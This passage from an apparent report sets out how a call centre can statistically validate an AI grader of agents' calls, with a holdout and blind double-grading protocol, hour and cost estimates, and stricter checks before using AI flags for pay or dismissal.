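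Arawjo recommends an r² of at least 0.4. At that level, adding the AI's grades makes each human grade worth as much as about one and a half human grades alone. Below 0.2, the AI's grades aren't worth using for such comparisons. The grader in the running example has an r² of 0.21, just above that minimum. By Arawjo's formula, 500 human grades plus the AI's grades for the other 9,500 calls are worth about 625 human grades. Arawjo also gives a version of the rule based on kappa, with a minimum of 0.41. The same grader's kappa is 0.38, so it fails that version. The two versions can disagree because the relationship between kappa and r² depends on how often each grader flags calls.

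A grader that fails this test could still help choose which calls a supervisor should hear, because the calls it flags are still far more likely than random ones to contain violations.

These corrections don't fix individual workers' grades. After the call centre corrects its average from 13.2 to 4.0 per cent, the 960 false flags are still on agents' records, and the calculation doesn't identify them. The employer can't easily correct each agent's average either. Arawjo advises at least 30 human grades for each group in a comparison, with a minimum of 15. For 200 agents, even the minimum would mean grading 3,000 calls a month, which would take 1,500 hours.

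### A protocol for the call centre

Before anyone sees a result, the call centre's managers could write down what they will use the grades for and which errors they can tolerate. Suppose they want to coach agents using the whole form, and to treat misleading a customer as the most serious criterion. They require the lower end of the confidence interval to be at least 80 per cent for agreement on ordinary criteria, and at least 10 per cent for the precision of flags about misleading customers. They also decide to keep any criterion that fails off the form until someone rewrites it and it passes on new calls.

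They then choose graders who don't supervise the agents in question and didn't write the criteria. Each grader must first pass a test on calls with settled grades. Texas does this for its school exams and doesn't let scorers who fail grade, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023).

Managers adjust the form's wording on 50 calls that they won't use again. They then test it on a holdout, which is a set of calls that nobody involved in adjusting the form has seen. The holdout contains 300 calls drawn at random from the whole month and 100 from the calls flagged for misleading customers, also drawn at random. If managers change the wording after seeing the results, they need a new holdout. Relativity's *Prompt Criteria validation in Review Center* has the same rule for legal documents and warns that validation doesn't check for human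 error.

Two people grade each of the 400 calls from the recording, so they can notice mistakes in the transcript. They don't see the AI's grade or each other's. If each is right about whether the worker misled the customer in 90 per cent of calls, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on 18 per cent, or 72 calls. A senior grader settles those. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) used a stricter version for conversations with AI voice agents, in which three trained people graded each conversation and a fourth, more senior person decided cases with high disagreement. Finally, someone compares every apparent violation with the price list.

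| Work before launch | Calls | Hours |
|---|---:|---:|
| Adjusting the form, one grader | 50 | 25 |
| Random sample, two graders | 300 | 300 |
| Extra flags, two graders | 100 | 100 |
| Disputes about misleading customers | about 72 | 36 |
| Checking apparent violations against the price list | about 50 | 12 |
| **Total** | | **473** |

The random sample covers every criterion on the form. If the AI agrees with the settled grades on 270 of 300 calls for an ordinary criterion, the interval runs from 86 to 93 per cent, so the criterion passes. The random sample also contains about 40 flags for misleading customers, and the extra flags bring the total to 140. If 38 of the 140 are correct, precision is between about 20 and 35 per cent, so the flags also pass the test for coaching. Managers should report each criterion separately.

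The check is still too small to measure the catch rate. The random sample contains only about 12 violations, and if the AI catches 11, the interval runs from 65 to 99 per cent. Continuing double grading after launch narrows this interval. Each week, people grade 50 random calls without seeing the AI's grades, and a second person regrades ten of them to measure how consistent the humans are. This takes about 30 hours a week and also supplies the figures for the control chart described earlier. After a year, it will have found about 104 violations. If the AI caught 94 of them, the interval would run from 83 to 95 per cent, provided that the AI hasn't changed during the year.

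The same weekly calls can show whether the AI wrongly flags some groups more often. If managers are worried about an accent shared by 20 of the 200 agents, a random 50 calls will include only about five of theirs. Managers can instead draw half of the weekly calls from that group and weight the results to correct for this when they calculate the overall average. After about 18 weeks they would have 430 compliant calls from each group, enough to detect a difference between wrong-flag rates of 5 and 10 per cent if calls by the same agent were independent. Because those calls are not independent, it would take longer, and 20 agents may never be enough. In the meantime, managers can test the AI without human grading by changing the names in transcripts and having it grade them again, as Mayilvaghanan and colleagues did.

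Texas does much more double grading. Software scores the written answers first, then trained people score at least 25 per cent of them, and staff monitor the results daily. When a person has scored an answer, the human score is the one used. Answers that the software is unsure about also go to people. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports that the software performed badly on those answers, so the routing was sending people the right ones. The report measures the software's overall performance on a full random sample, because a sample of difficult answers would make it look worse than it is. Having people grade a quarter of the call centre's calls would take 1,250 hours a month.

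### Coaching, pay and dismissal

An employer that only wants to choose calls for coaching doesn't need the full protocol. For a rare criterion, the 30-hour check of flags is enough, as long as the flags aren't used in appraisals. Decisions about pay and dismissal require more checking, mostly of individual flags rather than the grader.

| Use of the grade | Check of the grader | Check of each flag |
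|---|---|---|
| Coaching | 30 random flags, mixed with passed calls | Supervisor listens before speaking to the agent |
| Pay | Full protocol, results by group, repeated after changes | One blind grader upholds it, and the agent can respond before losing money |
| Dismissal | Full protocol, but no result is sufficient by itself | Two blind graders uphold it, and an investigator checks the facts and hears the agent's account |

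The previous section estimated that one blind grader could raise the precision of flags from 27 to 77 per cent. If a second blind grader also has to agree, and all the mistakes are unrelated, about 292 correct flags and 10 false ones remain, for a precision of 97 per cent. But a wrong price list or a garbled recording could mislead both graders, so the agent's account is still necessary. The AI's flag should only open an investigation, and any dismissal should be based on the recording, the price list and the agent's explanation.

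The call centre can assign two graders to each dismissal case because such cases are rare. Reviewing pay deductions is harder. Blind review of every flag, with passed calls mixed in, covers 2,640 calls and takes 1,320 hours a month. At MaxContact's ratio of one reviewer for every 25 agents, this call centre would have eight reviewers. Reviewers generally have 6.5 working hours a day, according to Call Centre Helper's *Quality Assurance Staff to Agent Ratio*. In a month of 21 working days, the eight would have about 1,090 hours for all their work, so the call centre can't responsibly deduct pay for these flags.

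If a better AI grader wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of compliant calls, there would be 456 flags a month. Blind review would take 456 hours, and one blind grader would be enough to raise precision to about 97 per cent. Alternatively, the employer could pay a team bonus based on a common criterion, such as explaining the next steps, and correct each team's average with at least 30 human grades. This avoids penalising one agent for one wrong grade, but it rewards agents for their colleagues' work.

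### The objection of cost

Managers may object that few employers can afford such a check. Call Centre Helper says that most contact centres lack the resources to evaluate a statistically valid sample by hand. The hours above cover only one serious criterion, and each additional criterion would add well over 100 hours. If careful checks are too expensive, employers may go back to relying on a supervisor's impression of three calls, or use the AI without checking it.

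The objection is weaker than it sounds for a large call centre, which would review some calls by hand anyway. MaxContact puts the industry average for manual review at about 5 per cent of calls, which for this call centre is 500 calls and 250 hours a month. The full protocol therefore takes slightly fewer hours than two months of this reviewing, and the weekly double grading takes about half as many hours as the reviewing does. The employer can use some of its existing review hours for these checks, as long as it draws the calls at random and hides the AI's grades from the reviewers. With these checks, AI grading still saves money, though less than a vendor might promise.

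Texas made a similar tradeoff by automating most of the scoring but still paying people to score about a quarter of the answers. State officials estimated that using only human scorers would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year, according to the News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*.

Small employers have a better case that the full check is too much work. A call centre with 20 agents takes 1,000 calls a month, but it must check almost as many calls as a large centre to get the same margin of error. At the 5 per cent average, it reviews 50 calls a month by hand, which takes 25 hours, so the full protocol would use up about a year and a half of its reviewing time. A vendor could reduce the work by running one large check for many customers. Each employer would still have to test a few dozen of its own flags, because precision depends on how often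 its own agents break the rule. The Virginia court's order lets a party object that the sample sizes are unduly burdensome and ask for smaller ones. A small call centre can likewise do a smaller check if it limits how it uses the grades. Thirty hours of checking flags is enough to start coaching, and the employer can leave AI grades out of pay and discipline.
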